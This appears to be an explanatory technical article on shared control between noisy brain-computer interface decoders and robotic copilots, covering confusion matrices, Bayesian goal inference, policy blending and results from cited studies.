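# Shared control between a noisy human intent decoder and an autonomous agent: how copilot designs guard against misclassified commands

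## What decoders, copilots and command errors are

A brain-computer interface (BCI) measures a person's brain activity and turns it into instructions for a device, such as a cursor, a wheelchair or a robot arm. Most intended users have lost control of their limbs through spinal cord injury, stroke or a degenerative disease, while their thinking remains intact. A program called the decoder translates the brain activity, and each of its outputs, such as "left" or a velocity, is a command. Decoders often make mistakes, so many designs add a copilot, an autonomous agent with its own sensors that shares control of the device with the user and may complete, change or refuse a command.

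A command is only evidence of the user's goal, such as drinking from a particular glass. The goal usually takes many commands to reach, and no sensor on the device can observe it directly.

### One command, from intention to movement

In one example, a robot arm sits on a table with a glass of water to its left and a kettle that has just boiled to its right. The user wants the water. The decoder can output "left", "right", "grasp" or "rest", where "rest" means that the user intends no command.

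To send "left", the user imagines moving the left hand. Imagined movement, like real movement, weakens certain brain rhythms (roughly 8–13 and 14–30 cycles per second) over the motor areas on the opposite side of the head. The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Edelman, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this drop as one of the standard signals for controlling devices. Electroencephalography (EEG) records it through electrodes on the scalp. The skull and the fluid around the brain blur and weaken the signal, as *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) explains, and blinks, muscle activity and electrical interference add noise.

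The next steps vary between systems. One example comes from Tscherniak, Thiemann and colleagues (2026), whose team entered the 2024 Cybathlon, a competition for people with disabilities who use assistive technology. *Improving motor imagery decoding methods for an EEG-based mobile brain-computer interface* describes their system, which uses a 24-channel EEG device. Software filters the recording, removes artifacts and computes features from a sliding window of signal. A neural network, the classifier, then assigns a probability to each of three classes: rest and two kinds of imagined movement. Raw classifications arrive too fast to use directly as commands, so a further stage averages the probabilities in a rolling buffer and passes on the most probable class. The probability of that class is the decoder's confidence, which may not match its accuracy. In a well-calibrated decoder, outputs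 with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

In the Cybathlon system, the decoded command went straight to a video game. In shared control, it goes first to the copilot, which also receives inputs such as camera images and the arm's joint positions. A rule called arbitration sets how much the command and the autonomous policy each determine the movement. The user then sees where the arm went and uses that to decide what to imagine next.

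The loop is slow. Tscherniak and colleagues measured 117 milliseconds of computing time, but the filter added 500 and the window 1,000, for a total delay of about 1.6 seconds. They cite a recommended limit of 250 milliseconds for this kind of control. An arm moving at 20 centimetres per second covers 32 centimetres in 1.6 seconds, so the user's reaction to a mistake comes late even if it is decoded perfectly.

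The decoded signal also carries very little information. *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control* (Padfield, Camilleri and colleagues, 2022) covers 66 studies of EEG-controlled moving devices. In those studies, systems using ordinary imagined movement tended to offer four commands or fewer. Reaching for a glass, gripping it and keeping it level takes many more than that, so the copilot has to supply the rest.

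Other signals can make errors more or less likely, but they don't eliminate them. Electrodes inside the skull give a much cleaner recording but require surgery. Electromyography (EMG), which records muscle signals, requires some muscle that still responds. *Long-term electromyography-based virtual reality training for chronic upper-limb motor paralysis after stroke* reports average accuracies between 83% and 94% across four movements in two stroke patients, with large variations due to electrode condition and fatigue. *NeuroCommitSSM* (Sultan, Sangani and colleagues, 2026) points out that stray muscle activity in daily life can also trigger a device by accident. Eye tracking is fast, but it suffers from noise, blocked views and drifting calibration. A more basic problem is that people also look at things they want to avoid, such as a hot kettle.

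### Four ways for a command to go wrong

A false activation occurs when the decoder outputs a command while the user intends none. For example, the user may be resting and chatting to a visitor when the decoder outputs "right" and the arm moves.

The remaining errors happen while the user does intend something. If the user intends "left" and the decoder outputs "grasp" with nothing in reach, the gripper closes on empty air and the user loses a few seconds. If the decoder outputs "right" instead, the arm swings into the kettle. Both are misclassifications, and the decoder may be equally confident in both, but only the second is dangerous. The danger depends entirely on where the arm and the kettle are, and the EEG carries no information about that.

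The fourth error is the wrong goal. It can build up from a run of misread directions, or come from a single misreading when the system decodes the object itself. *Robotic Grasping and Placement Controlled by EEG-Based Hybrid Visual and Motor Imagery* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the second kind. Users pictured one of three fruits to choose what the robot should pick up, then imagined a left or right hand movement to choose where it should go. In live tests with four people, the decoder got the fruit right 40% of the time (guessing gives 33%) and the placement right 63% of the time (guessing gives 50%). The whole task succeeded in 21% of attempts. Guessing both choices would succeed about 17% of the time if the robot never fumbled. When the goal is wrong, the movement itself can still look flawless, as when the arm smoothly approaches a kettle the user didn't want,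 grips it properly and brings it to them.

Three other events can look the same as a misclassified command to an observer, but the decoder works correctly in each, so a better decoder would not prevent them. The user may mistakenly imagine the right hand while meaning the left. The user may change their mind, so that a correct "left" from a second and a half ago no longer matches what they want. Or the copilot may misinterpret a correct "left", for example as a detour around an obstacle on the way to the kettle.

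User errors and decoder errors are hard to tell apart, even for the user. *Experience of Virtual Help in a Simulated BCI Stroke Rehabilitation Serious Game* reports that stroke patients in rehabilitation do not know whether they are imagining the movement correctly or whether they triggered the device at all. Tscherniak and colleagues could not score their decoder during the Cybathlon game because they had no record of what the pilot was thinking at each moment. Accuracy figures therefore mostly come from cued tests, where a screen shows which movement to imagine and a user's mistake is counted as the decoder's.

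### Reading a confusion matrix

A single accuracy figure hides which mistakes a decoder makes. The confusion matrix shows them. In the definition that Kim, Ballyk and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use, each row stands for something the user intends, each column for something the decoder may output, and each cell gives the probability of that output given that intention. Every row adds up to 1, or 100%. Here is an invented matrix for the arm on the table:

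| User intends | "left" | "right" | "grasp" | "rest" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 70% | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| right | 20% | 65% | 5% | 10% |
| grasp | 5% | 5% | 80% | 10% |
| rest | 4% | 4% | 2% | 90% |

The diagonal holds the correct outputs, which average about 76%. When the user wants the glass (top row), 15% of attempts send the arm towards the kettle, 5% close the gripper and 10% do nothing. The bottom row holds the false activations, which total 10%.

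The copilot has the reverse problem of inferring from a decoded "right" whether the user meant it. If all four intentions are equally common, the probability that the user meant it is 65 out of 89, or 73%. But people spend most of their time not commanding anything. If the user rests 90% of the time and splits the remaining time evenly among the other three intentions, only about a third of the "right" commands from the same decoder are genuine, and more than half come from rest.

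Swapping two numbers in the top row, so that 5% of "left" attempts come out as "right" and 15% as "grasp", leaves accuracy unchanged, but the arm heads for the kettle a third as often. Kim and colleagues tested this kind of effect in a simulated reaching task with four goals. They constructed five matrices, all with 50% accuracy, and for each one added up how much further the planner stayed from the target than a planner given the true goal. The total for the worst matrix was seven times that for the best.

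They also give an example with real EEG, in which two decoders tied at 35.1% accuracy on validation data but differed almost tenfold in simulated performance. This is weaker evidence than the constructed matrices because the decoders were no longer tied on the fresh data used in the simulation, where the better one scored 48% and the other 35%. Kim and colleagues also note that EEG decoders confuse the left and right hands more readily than the feet and tongue, which is a problem when a user has to choose between objects on opposite sides.

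Researchers estimate a matrix by counting how often each output followed each cue and dividing by the row total. *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) warns that large matrices are often unreliable because test data are scarce. Small matrices can be unreliable for the same reason. In a live test with their second user, Tscherniak and colleagues recorded a 100% success rate on rest, but their totals imply only eight or nine rest trials. A decoder that fired falsely in a fifth of rest periods would still complete that many trials without an error about one time in seven.

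### How accurate decoders are now

The most common test is also the simplest: telling imagined left-hand movement from imagined right-hand movement, where guessing is right 50% of the time. Vasques, Barbaste and Oullier (2026), in *Subject-Level Heterogeneity in EEG Motor Imagery Decoding*, ran more than 200,000 combinations of processing steps and classifiers, many of them small neural networks, on three public datasets, training and testing within the same session. The best family of methods averaged 71% accuracy over 52 people in one dataset and about 60% over 109 people in another. It reached 83% in the third, which has only four people.

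Neural networks designed for EEG do better on some recordings. *A multi-day and high-quality EEG dataset for motor imagery brain-computer interface* reports accuracies of 85% for two commands and 77% for three, in 62 healthy participants. *Cognitive load gating system in motor imagery BCIs* gives a lower range of 55–65% on two commands for untrained users with few electrodes.

A decoder's accuracy in the laboratory doesn't reliably predict how well people can complete tasks with it. The Cybathlon decoder reached 84% accuracy on three classes in offline analysis of its pilot's data, but at the competition the pilot completed only one of ten tasks in the eight minutes allowed. Tscherniak and colleagues blame stress, the surroundings and the delay in the control loop. Results from healthy volunteers can also be a poor guide to results in patients. Wang and colleagues describe a robotic glove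 for stroke rehabilitation, controlled by imagined movement combined with responses to flickering lights. Its decoder scored 96% in healthy people and 63% in stroke patients.

A decoder also has to work on days after the one it was trained on. In *EEG-MFTNet*, Andrikopoulos and Mehrkanoon (2026) trained a decoder on each person's first session and tested it on four later ones. Their new network averaged 58.9% accuracy at telling left from right, compared with 53.7% for EEGNet, an older standard. A couple of the 25 participants stayed above 90%, but four stayed below 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

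A classifier trained on one day's recordings can misclassify commands on another day because the signal patterns for "left" and "right" have changed. Shen and Degras (2026), in *A confidence-gated source selection strategy for cross-session transfer in brain–computer interfaces*, list the causes as changes in electrode contact, slight shifts in cap position, fatigue and attention. The Cybathlon team retrained its classifier before every session, which takes about half an hour.

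Decoders that use implanted electrodes also become less accurate over time, because the electrodes shift, the hardware degrades and the neurons change. In *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, Wilson, Stein and colleagues (2025) analysed five years of recordings from one person with implanted electrodes. When they applied an old decoder to data from one to two weeks later, it typically added a constant drift about 79% as strong as the user's full effort, enough to make control almost impossible. Software can subtract a constant drift fairly easily, but it is harder to correct for neurons that have changed which direction they respond to.

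Some people never gain usable control of a brain-computer interface (BCI) through imagined movement, a problem researchers call "BCI illiteracy". Duan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Neurophysiological Stratification Framework for Intermediate Motor Imagery-BCI Users*, quote estimates of how common it is that include 6.7%, 15–30% and over 50%. The estimates differ partly because some studies set the threshold at 60% accuracy and others at 70%. The choice matters a lot, since 70% of participants in one study they cite scored between 60% and 80%.

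The underlying problem is that some people's brains don't produce patterns at the scalp that are distinct enough for a classifier to separate. Anatomy, attention and anxiety all play a part. Often the problem affects only one kind of signal. In a dataset that Wang and colleagues discuss, 53.7% of people could not use imagined movement, but only about 10% failed with responses to flickering lights, and nobody failed with every method. The problem may also affect only one hand. Duan and colleagues sorted 109 people by their brain responses and found that 39% did well with one hand and poorly with the other. A classifier can favour the stronger hand, so one row of such a user's confusion matrix may be far worse than the rest.

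### Why movement raises the stakes

A user can delete a wrongly typed letter but can't undo a scald. *Gated Uncertainty-Aware Runtime Dual Invariants for Neural Signal-Controlled Robotics* (2025) lists uncontrolled activation and delayed shutdown as physical risks to the user of assistive hardware, and Tscherniak and colleagues acknowledge that small errors are tolerable in games but mostly would not be in real devices.

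Moving devices also give the decoder more chances to fail. A speller can wait until it has collected enough evidence for one letter. A wheelchair or arm needs a steady stream of commands to move smoothly, and 81% of the studies in Padfield and colleagues' review let users issue commands at any time instead of in fixed slots. One system they mention executes 16 commands per second. At that rate, a decoder with 99% accuracy would produce a wrong command every six seconds on average. Neighbouring commands rely on overlapping stretches of signal, so the errors would tend to cluster and push the device further the wrong way.

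Even a robot that can locate the glass and the kettle, plan a safe path to either and pick it up still needs the decoder, because the camera image contains no information about which object the user wants, or whether they want anything right now. Sultan and colleagues make a similar distinction, between whether the robot can act and whether the user is ready for it to. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, argue that the human should stay in the lead because autonomous systems often lack common sense and a feel for human values. Better robots would weaken that argument, but would not supply the missing information about what the user wants. A perfect arm attached to Liu and colleagues' decoder would still pick up the wrong fruit 60% of the time. The designers also can't forbid the arm to touch the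 kettle, because the user will sometimes want tea.

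## Inferring a goal from a stream of unreliable commands

A wrongly inferred goal does damage for longer than a misread command. Suppose a robot arm moves two centimetres per command. One misread "right" puts it two centimetres off course, and the next correct "left" brings it back. But if the copilot infers that the user wants the kettle when they want the glass, every later movement goes to the wrong place. The copilot doesn't have to choose a goal after one command, though. It can combine everything the decoder has output so far, and many pieces of weak evidence can add up to strong evidence.

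The standard way to infer a goal from unreliable commands is recursive Bayesian inference. The copilot assigns a probability to each possible goal and updates these probabilities, together called its belief, after every command.

### Adding up the evidence

The copilot starts with a prior, the probability it assigns to each goal before any command arrives. If it has no reason to favour either object, it gives the glass and the kettle 50% each. When a command arrives, the copilot looks up in the confusion matrix how probable that command would be under each goal (the likelihood). It multiplies each goal's probability by its likelihood and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The rescaled probabilities become the prior for the next command.

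A simple decoder with two outputs, "left" and "right", might be correct 70% of the time in both directions. A "left" is 70% likely if the user wants the glass and 30% likely if they want the kettle, so it multiplies the odds in favour of the glass by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. A "right" divides them by the same number, so one "left" and one "right" cancel out, and the order of the commands doesn't matter. If "left" is ahead by n commands, the odds in favour of the glass are (0.7/0.3)^n. The last column below gives the average number of commands needed for either goal to reach that lead.

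| Net lead | Odds | Probability of the leading goal | Average commands needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 70% | 1 |
| 2 | 5.4 to 1 | 84% | 3.4 |
| 3 | 12.7 to 1 | 93% | 6.4 |
| 4 | 29.6 to 1 | 97% | 9.3 |
| 6 | 161 to 1 | 99% | 14.8 |

A mediocre decoder can identify the goal quite reliably if the user can wait. At one new command per second, reaching 99% reliability takes about 15 seconds, and until then the arm must either stay still or move toward a guessed goal.

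Real confusion matrices are uneven, so some commands are stronger evidence of the user's goal than others. In the four-command matrix for the arm on the table, the decoder output "left" 70% of the time when the user intended left and 20% when they intended right, so a "left" multiplies the odds of the glass over the kettle by 3.5. A "right" divides them by 4.3. "Grasp" and "rest" were equally common in both rows, so they don't change the odds. The relevant row also depends on where the arm is. Once the gripper surrounds the glass, a user who wants water intends "grasp" instead of "left".

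The prior matters most at the start. If the user fetches water four times as often as tea, the copilot can start with odds of 4 to 1 in favor of the glass. With the 70% decoder, a user who wants tea then needs about 1.6 commands' worth of evidence to bring the odds to even.

A joystick has no confusion matrix, so the likelihood must come from another source. Jain and Argall (2018), in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, compare the user's push with the direction the autonomous policy would take towards each goal, and treat a close match as evidence for that goal. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) describes the same kind of update as part of the standard pipeline, in which the resulting belief sets how strongly the robot assists.

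Some evidence suggests that the method works with EEG. Wirth, Toth and Arvaneh (2023), in *Bayesian learning from multi-way EEG feedback for robot navigation and target identification*, simulated a robot searching a grid for a square that only the user knew. The decoder sorted the user's brain response to each move into four classes, such as "closer to the target" and "stepped off the target". The likelihoods came from each person's confusion matrix. A robot that used only the latest output found the target 55% of the time on a grid of 9 squares and 6% of the time on a grid of 400. With Bayesian updating and the strictest threshold for declaring a target, it found the target 98% of the time on both grids.

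On the small grid, the Bayesian robot's successful searches took longer, averaging 9.6 steps (adjusted for starting distance) compared with 3.9 for the robot that acted on the latest output. With the loosest threshold, the Bayesian robot found only 62% of targets, so most of the benefit came from waiting for more evidence.

The 98% probably overstates how well the method would work with a live user. The EEG came from eight people who had watched a robot earlier, and after each simulated move the program drew one of their recorded responses at random from the appropriate class. This makes successive errors independent, as the multiplication requires, but a live user who loses concentration for a minute will produce a run of errors.

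### When errors come in runs

Overlapping windows are the most obvious cause of runs of identical errors. If a decoder uses one second of signal and outputs ten commands per second, consecutive commands share 90% of their data. A blink that turns one output into "right" will probably do the same to several more. In the extreme case, six matching outputs from nearly the same stretch of signal provide only as much evidence as one, so a copilot that treats them as independent calculates 99% confidence when the correct figure is still 70%.

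The copilot can correct for overlap between windows by scaling the evidence down. If each stretch of signal appears in two windows, the copilot should treat a net lead of six roughly as it would a net lead of three, with 93% confidence instead of 99%.

*CoupleFlow* (Alavi and Williamson, 2026) counts independent evidence for a different task, identifying from brain recordings which of several talkers a person is listening to. Its formula for accuracy depends on the number of effectively independent samples in a window. The recordings had 64 samples per second, but a simple linear decoder's results fitted the formula when only about ten per second counted as independent.

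Their experiments also show how slowly evidence can accumulate when its strength isn't overstated. Across 14 combinations of dataset and task, the formula predicted accuracy for windows from 1 to 60 seconds with an average error below two percentage points, using only one fitted number per combination. Reaching 95% accuracy took between 7 and 170 seconds of EEG. Those times don't carry over to imagined movement, but they give reason to doubt that a few more seconds will always be enough.

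Scaling down for overlap doesn't help with slower changes, such as a cap that slips or a user who gets tired. Suppose that by the afternoon the decoder recognises an intended "left" only 40% of the time, while the copilot still uses the morning's matrix. A user who wants the glass then produces more "right" commands than "left" ones. The copilot's belief that the user wants the kettle climbs towards 99%, and extra commands only push it higher.

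The matrix can also be wrong from the first day. *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals* (2024) describes EEG recordings from watermelons, which have no intentions to decode. Classifiers still recovered the labels researchers had assigned when the training and test data included pieces of the same continuous stretch of recording, because they had learned to recognise the stretch. If a test with this flaw measures a 70% accurate decoder as 85% accurate, the copilot will calculate a probability of 97% at a net lead of two, when the correct figure is 84%.

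### When the goal changes or was never on the list

The simple calculation also assumes that the user sticks to one goal. If "left" is ahead by six commands and the user then decides on tea, "right" has to make up those six commands before the odds are even again. With the 70% decoder, that takes 15 commands on average, and the copilot favours the glass until then.

Jain and Argall deal with this by giving the user a 10% probability of switching goals at every step, so before each update the copilot moves a tenth of each goal's probability to the other goals. With the same setting in the glass-and-kettle example, the probability of the glass can never exceed 92%, however many times the decoder outputs "left", and two "right" commands in a row are enough to make the kettle the favourite. The copilot switches even if both commands are decoding errors. A 70% decoder gets both commands in any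 given pair wrong 9% of the time, so a copilot that adapts quickly to a change of mind will also switch goals by mistake fairly often.

Twelve able-bodied novices tested the approach by steering a robot arm with a joystick, sometimes changing goals midway. An older method that also used the history of the movement, but assumed a fixed goal, often assigned high probability to the wrong goal after a change. The new method recovered after a delay and assigned significantly better probabilities in those trials. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the switching term, because the two methods also calculated likelihoods differently. A joystick also gives a far cleaner signal than EEG.

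At the other extreme, the copilot can discard all earlier evidence. *Towards Probabilistic Inference of Human Motor Intentions by Assistive Mobile Robots* (Zhou, Menassa and Kamat, 2025) describes a simulated wheelchair that decides from EEG whether the user wants to speed up or slow down. The wheelchair resets the prior to 50–50 at every step, since carrying its estimate forward could lock in an early mistake and keep it accelerating. That concern is reasonable for a wheelchair, but the reset also prevents it from combining evidence across steps, so a decoder that is 70% accurate stays at 70%.

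None of this helps if the user's goal is missing from the list. The probabilities always add up to 100%, so if the user wants an unlisted sponge, the glass and the kettle still share all of the probability. If the sponge is to the left, the copilot will come to assign the glass a very high probability.

*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to generate new goals as the scene changes. After the user opens an oven, for example, the model might add "put food in the oven". The user's inputs then update the goals' probabilities in the usual way, and if the inputs fit none of the goals, the robot returns full control to the user. In a study with 12 participants, this method reduced the time users spent steering the arm themselves. A noisy brain decoder would make the rule for returning control harder to apply, because a command that fits no goal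 may be a misclassification.

### The pair of goals that the decoder confuses most

How long the copilot needs to infer the goal depends heavily on which goals the decoder mixes up. Kim and colleagues, whose equally accurate confusion matrices produced such different results, derived this dependence mathematically. In their model, the user has one of K equally likely goals and keeps it for the whole episode. At each time step the decoder outputs either a goal, according to its confusion matrix, or nothing. The outputs are independent of each other and of the robot's position. The planner picks the most probable goal so far and steers the robot straight toward it. Its regret is the sum, over all steps, of how much farther the robot is from the target than it would be if the planner knew the goal.

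The central quantity is the Chernoff information, which measures how quickly the evidence separates two goals, i and j. It is Γ_ij = −ln min_s Σ_m C_im^(1−s) C_jm^s, where C_i and C_j are the goals' rows in the confusion matrix, m ranges over the possible outputs, and s is between 0 and 1. Steps without an output make Γ_ij smaller. If the two rows are identical, the sum is 1 and Γ_ij is zero. For the 70% decoder with two goals, the smallest sum is 2√(0.7 × 0.3), or 0.917, and Γ_ij is 0.087.

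This controls the regret because, if the user wants i, the planner can pick j only when the outputs so far are at least as likely under j as under i. The likelihood under j divided by the likelihood under i is then at least 1, and so is this ratio raised to the power s. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a positive quantity reaches 1 is no greater than its average. Since the outputs are independent, the average here is the sum from the previous paragraph raised to the power t. The probability of picking j after t steps is therefore at most e^(−tΓ_ij). For the 70% decoder, this gives a loose bound of 17% after 20 commands, compared with an actual error rate of about 3%.

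Adding up these bounds over all wrong goals and all time steps gives what Kim and colleagues call the identification envelope:

U = (1/K) Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) 1/(e^Γ_ij − 1)

The envelope is an upper bound on the expected number of steps the planner spends heading for a wrong goal. It is finite whenever all rows of the matrix differ, because the error bounds shrink geometrically. For the 70% decoder, it is about 11 steps, however long the episode lasts. Multiplying it by the largest possible loss from a wrong step gives an upper bound on the regret.

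If two rows are identical, the outputs contain no information about which of those two goals the user wants, so the planner can only guess between them. It then picks a wrong goal with probability at least 1/K at every step, and the regret grows in proportion to time. Kim and colleagues point out that this could happen to a decoder with 90% accuracy, but this requires at least ten goals. With four goals, two identical rows limit accuracy to 75%.

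Bounded regret can still be too high for the system to be useful. In the simulation with five matrices at 50% accuracy, regret over 600 steps rose from 22.7 for the best matrix to 162.6 for the worst, as the Γ of the most confusable pair fell from 0.046 to 0.00007. The theorem still bounds the regret for the worst matrix, because no two of its rows are identical, but at that Γ the error bound for the pair takes about 14,000 steps to fall by two thirds.

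The two real EEG decoders that tied on validation accuracy are weak support for the envelope. The envelope favoured the right decoder, 99 to 171, and on fresh data that decoder had a regret of 11.3, compared with 108.8 for the other. But that decoder was also more accurate on the fresh data, the matrices were based on about 14 trials per class, and a random choice between two decoders would be right half the time.

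The envelope performed poorly in a larger test on EEG. Kim and colleagues compared 417 pairs of decoders with matched accuracy, from 46 people, and checked whether the envelope identified the decoder with the higher regret. It did so 56% of the time on average, and beat chance in only 24 of the 46 people. All of these decoders used the same kind of feature from the same signal, and their accuracy and worst-pair Γ had a correlation of 0.80. The envelope did much better, at about 77%, when the decoders drew on different sources, such as muscle signals, a sensor glove and motion sensors. So it looks useful for choosing between sensors, but not very useful for choosing between similar EEG decoders.

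The replay of the EEG data also supplies evidence unrealistically fast. It produces a new, independent output at each of 600 steps, which last 0.05 seconds each, or 30 seconds in total. A decoder with a one-second window gets only about 30 separate windows in that time. After 30 outputs, the error bound for the most confusable pair would have fallen only to 62% for the better decoder and 81% for the other.

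Kim and colleagues acknowledge that brain signals are correlated over time, and call their bounds "conservative" for that reason. This is right for their lower bound on the errors but not for their upper bound. Correlated outputs carry less information, so the planner takes longer to find the goal and the real regret can exceed the upper bound.

### Reading the goal only once

A good enough signal might make the stream of commands unnecessary. *NI-ACT* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that decodes the goal once, from a brief recording of a monkey's motor cortex, and leaves the rest to the robot. The test used existing recordings and a simulated arm, so no animal or person controlled the arm live.

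A neural network compressed one second of activity from 182 recorded units (roughly, individual neurons) into 128 numbers. A second network, the policy, received these numbers, camera images and the arm's joint positions. Three coloured cubes lay in three of seven possible directions. The policy learned from 207 demonstrations, in which each layout appeared with each cube as the target, so the images alone did not determine which cube to pick up. During an episode, the policy received new images about every half second, while the 128 numbers stayed the same.

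In 132 new scenes, the arm lifted the correct cube 81.1% of the time. The rate was 68.9% when the policy received only a label for the decoded direction, and 65.2% when it received the direction as a pair of coordinates. The gap seems to come from grasping. In the 30 scenes where Li and colleagues compared the choice of cube, all three versions went for the correct cube every time but completed 27, 21 and 19 grasps, respectively.

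They then swapped in brain recordings for a different direction and changed nothing else. In 16 of 30 scenes, the new direction pointed at another cube. The arm lifted that cube 13 times, lifted nothing three times and never returned to the original. This is good evidence that the brain signal determines the choice, and it also shows what happens when the signal is misread. The cameras help the arm correct its approach to a cube, but the choice of cube depends only on the 128 numbers, which are never updated.

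The reading's error rate therefore limits the whole system. The network identified the direction correctly in 90.6% of held-out recordings. The 70% decoder does slightly better than that once it has a net lead of three, and its estimate can still change afterwards. With a weaker signal, from the primary motor cortex in the first second after the "go" cue, 31 of the 132 episodes began with the wrong direction. Even so, the arm rarely lifted a wrong cube, partly because the cubes were at least 90 degrees apart and a near miss usually pointed at bare table. Wrong picks would be more likely on a cluttered kitchen counter.

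Li and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong target can persist for an entire episode, and they leave revising it to future work. *A Real-Time Brain-Machine Interface Combining Motor Target and Trajectory Intent* (Shanechi, Williams and colleagues, 2013) had already tested something similar with monkeys controlling a cursor in real time. The decoder predicted one of four targets before the movement began, then combined that prediction with brain activity during the movement. The initial prediction was correct in 72% of trials, and the cursor reached the correct target in 77%. Using the later activity corrected 27% of the trials that had started with a wrong prediction, but made the cursor miss the correct target in 4% of those that had started with a correct one.

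The average combines very different results from the two animals. In one, the first reading was correct 73% of the time and the combined system succeeded in 82% of trials. In the other, whose recorded neurons carried little information about the movement, the figures were 71% and 67%.

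## Dividing control between the command and the autonomous policy

Once the copilot has a belief about the goal, arbitration determines how strongly it acts on that belief. The most common rule is a weighted average of the two inputs, called a linear blend:

action = (1 − γ) × user command + γ × copilot action

The weight γ (gamma) ranges from 0, where the user has full control, to 1, where the copilot does. In *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, Dragan and Srinivasa named this approach policy blending and showed that earlier methods were instances of it.

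Suppose a robot arm moves two centimetres per command, with a glass on its left and a kettle on its right. The copilot has correctly inferred that the user wants the glass, but the decoder outputs "right" by mistake. If the copilot's weight γ is 0.7, the arm still moves 0.8 centimetres left, so the misclassification only slows it down. If γ is 0.3, the arm moves 0.8 centimetres right.

By the same arithmetic, a copilot with the wrong goal is harder to overcome when the decoder is noisy. A decoder that is right 70% of the time moves the arm an average of 0.8 centimetres per command in the intended direction. That outweighs a copilot pulling two centimetres the other way only if γ is below 0.29, whereas the limit would be 0.5 with a perfect decoder. Assistance that a joystick user could easily overcome can therefore override someone using EEG.

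Blending also requires commands that can be averaged. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* gives the example of a user who commands "up" while the copilot proposes "right".

That 2019 paper's solution is to blend probabilities instead, so at γ = 0.3 the robot would follow the copilot's command three times out of ten.

Choosing γ is the harder problem. *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) concluded after a user study that γ should depend on the robot's confidence in both itself and the user. Most of the designs below use only the robot's confidence in itself.

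### How two safe paths can average into a crash

A wheelchair is moving forward at 0.5 metres per second towards a pillar two metres away. The user steers left at 0.3 metres per second and the copilot steers right at the same speed. Either command alone would move the chair 1.2 metres to the side by the time it reaches the pillar, and it needs only 0.6 metres to get past. At γ = 0.5 the sideways movements cancel out and the chair drives straight into the pillar. It hits the pillar at any γ between 0.25 and 0.75.

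Neither the decoder nor the copilot has made a mistake here. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) describes this flaw in linear blending, and *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) adds that it can occur even in simple, static scenes and is hard to predict. A real copilot would replan as the chair moved, which might avoid the problem. But near the midline, left and right are about equally good, so the copilot may still choose the opposite side from the decoded command.

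One remedy is for the copilot to keep several possible paths and follow the safe one closest to the user's command. The 2016 paper claims to prove that its own method, which considers everything the user and the robot might do, works as well as any possible alternative. That guarantee depends on an accurate model of the user, which is hard to get when the user is steering by EEG.

### Switching, or planning for every goal at once

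Switching is the special case in which γ is always 0 or 1. It never averages two paths, so it avoids the pillar problem, but a switch based on a wrong belief directs the whole movement toward the wrong goal. The handover can also be abrupt.

Blending and switching designs often predict one goal first and then help with that goal, which means they offer little help until the prediction is fairly confident. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, plan for all the goals at once. Their ideal copilot would choose the action with the lowest expected cost given its uncertainty about the goal. Calculating this exactly is intractable, so they use an approximation called hindsight optimization, which pretends that the copilot will learn the goal right after its next action. The copilot then minimises

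Σ_g b(g) × Q_g(a)

where b(g) is the probability of goal g, and Q_g(a) is the cost of taking action a now and then finishing the task in the best way for g.

A copilot can help before it knows which object the user wants by moving the gripper closer to both. Suppose the glass and the kettle are equally likely targets, and both are 30 centimetres ahead of the gripper, one 10 centimetres to the left and the other 10 centimetres to the right. A copilot that waits for a confident prediction does nothing. Moving 20 centimetres straight ahead leaves the gripper 14 centimetres from each object. Moving 20 centimetres directly towards the glass is worse on average, because it leaves the gripper 12 centimetres from the glass and 20 from the kettle, an average of 16.

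In a user study, people finished faster and with less input than with a predict-then-blend system, but their opinions were mixed because some missed having more control. The approximation assumes that the uncertainty is about to disappear, so it assigns no value to an action that only gathers information, such as asking the user a question.

### Blending with live brain signals

Downey, Weiss and colleagues (*Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided autonomous robotics improves neuroprosthetic arm performance*, 2016) tested blending with two people with tetraplegia, who controlled a robot arm through electrodes implanted in the brain. A camera recognised objects, and a library stored hand positions that would give a stable grip on each one. Around each position, the software defined a cone 25 centimetres long. Outside the cone, the user fully controlled where the hand went. Inside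 it, the copilot's share of control grew as the hand approached, reaching half at about 15 centimetres and 99.9% at the gripping position. The user still had to command the hand to close, and could take back control by steering out of the cone.

The main task was to move a cube onto a box. The first participant succeeded in 78% of 36 trials with blending and 22% of 36 without it. The second, whose electrodes were in a less suitable part of the brain, succeeded in 46% of 24 trials with blending and none without it. The researchers didn't tell them which mode was running, but both recognised when the assistance was active.

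The second participant then had to lift one of two cubes placed 10 centimetres apart, in 24 trials with blending and 24 without. The success rate was 92% with blending and 46% without. The participant lifted the wrong cube only once, in an assisted trial. In eight of the 13 unassisted failures the cube ended up out of reach, and in the other five time ran out. So blending mostly corrected clumsy movements near the object, and choosing the object was seldom a problem.

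This copilot treats closeness to an object as a sign of intent, so a hand that drifts into the kettle's cone because of decoder noise gets the same help as one that the user steered there. To steer back out, the user has to overcome the copilot's growing share of control, which could be a problem with a worse decoder.

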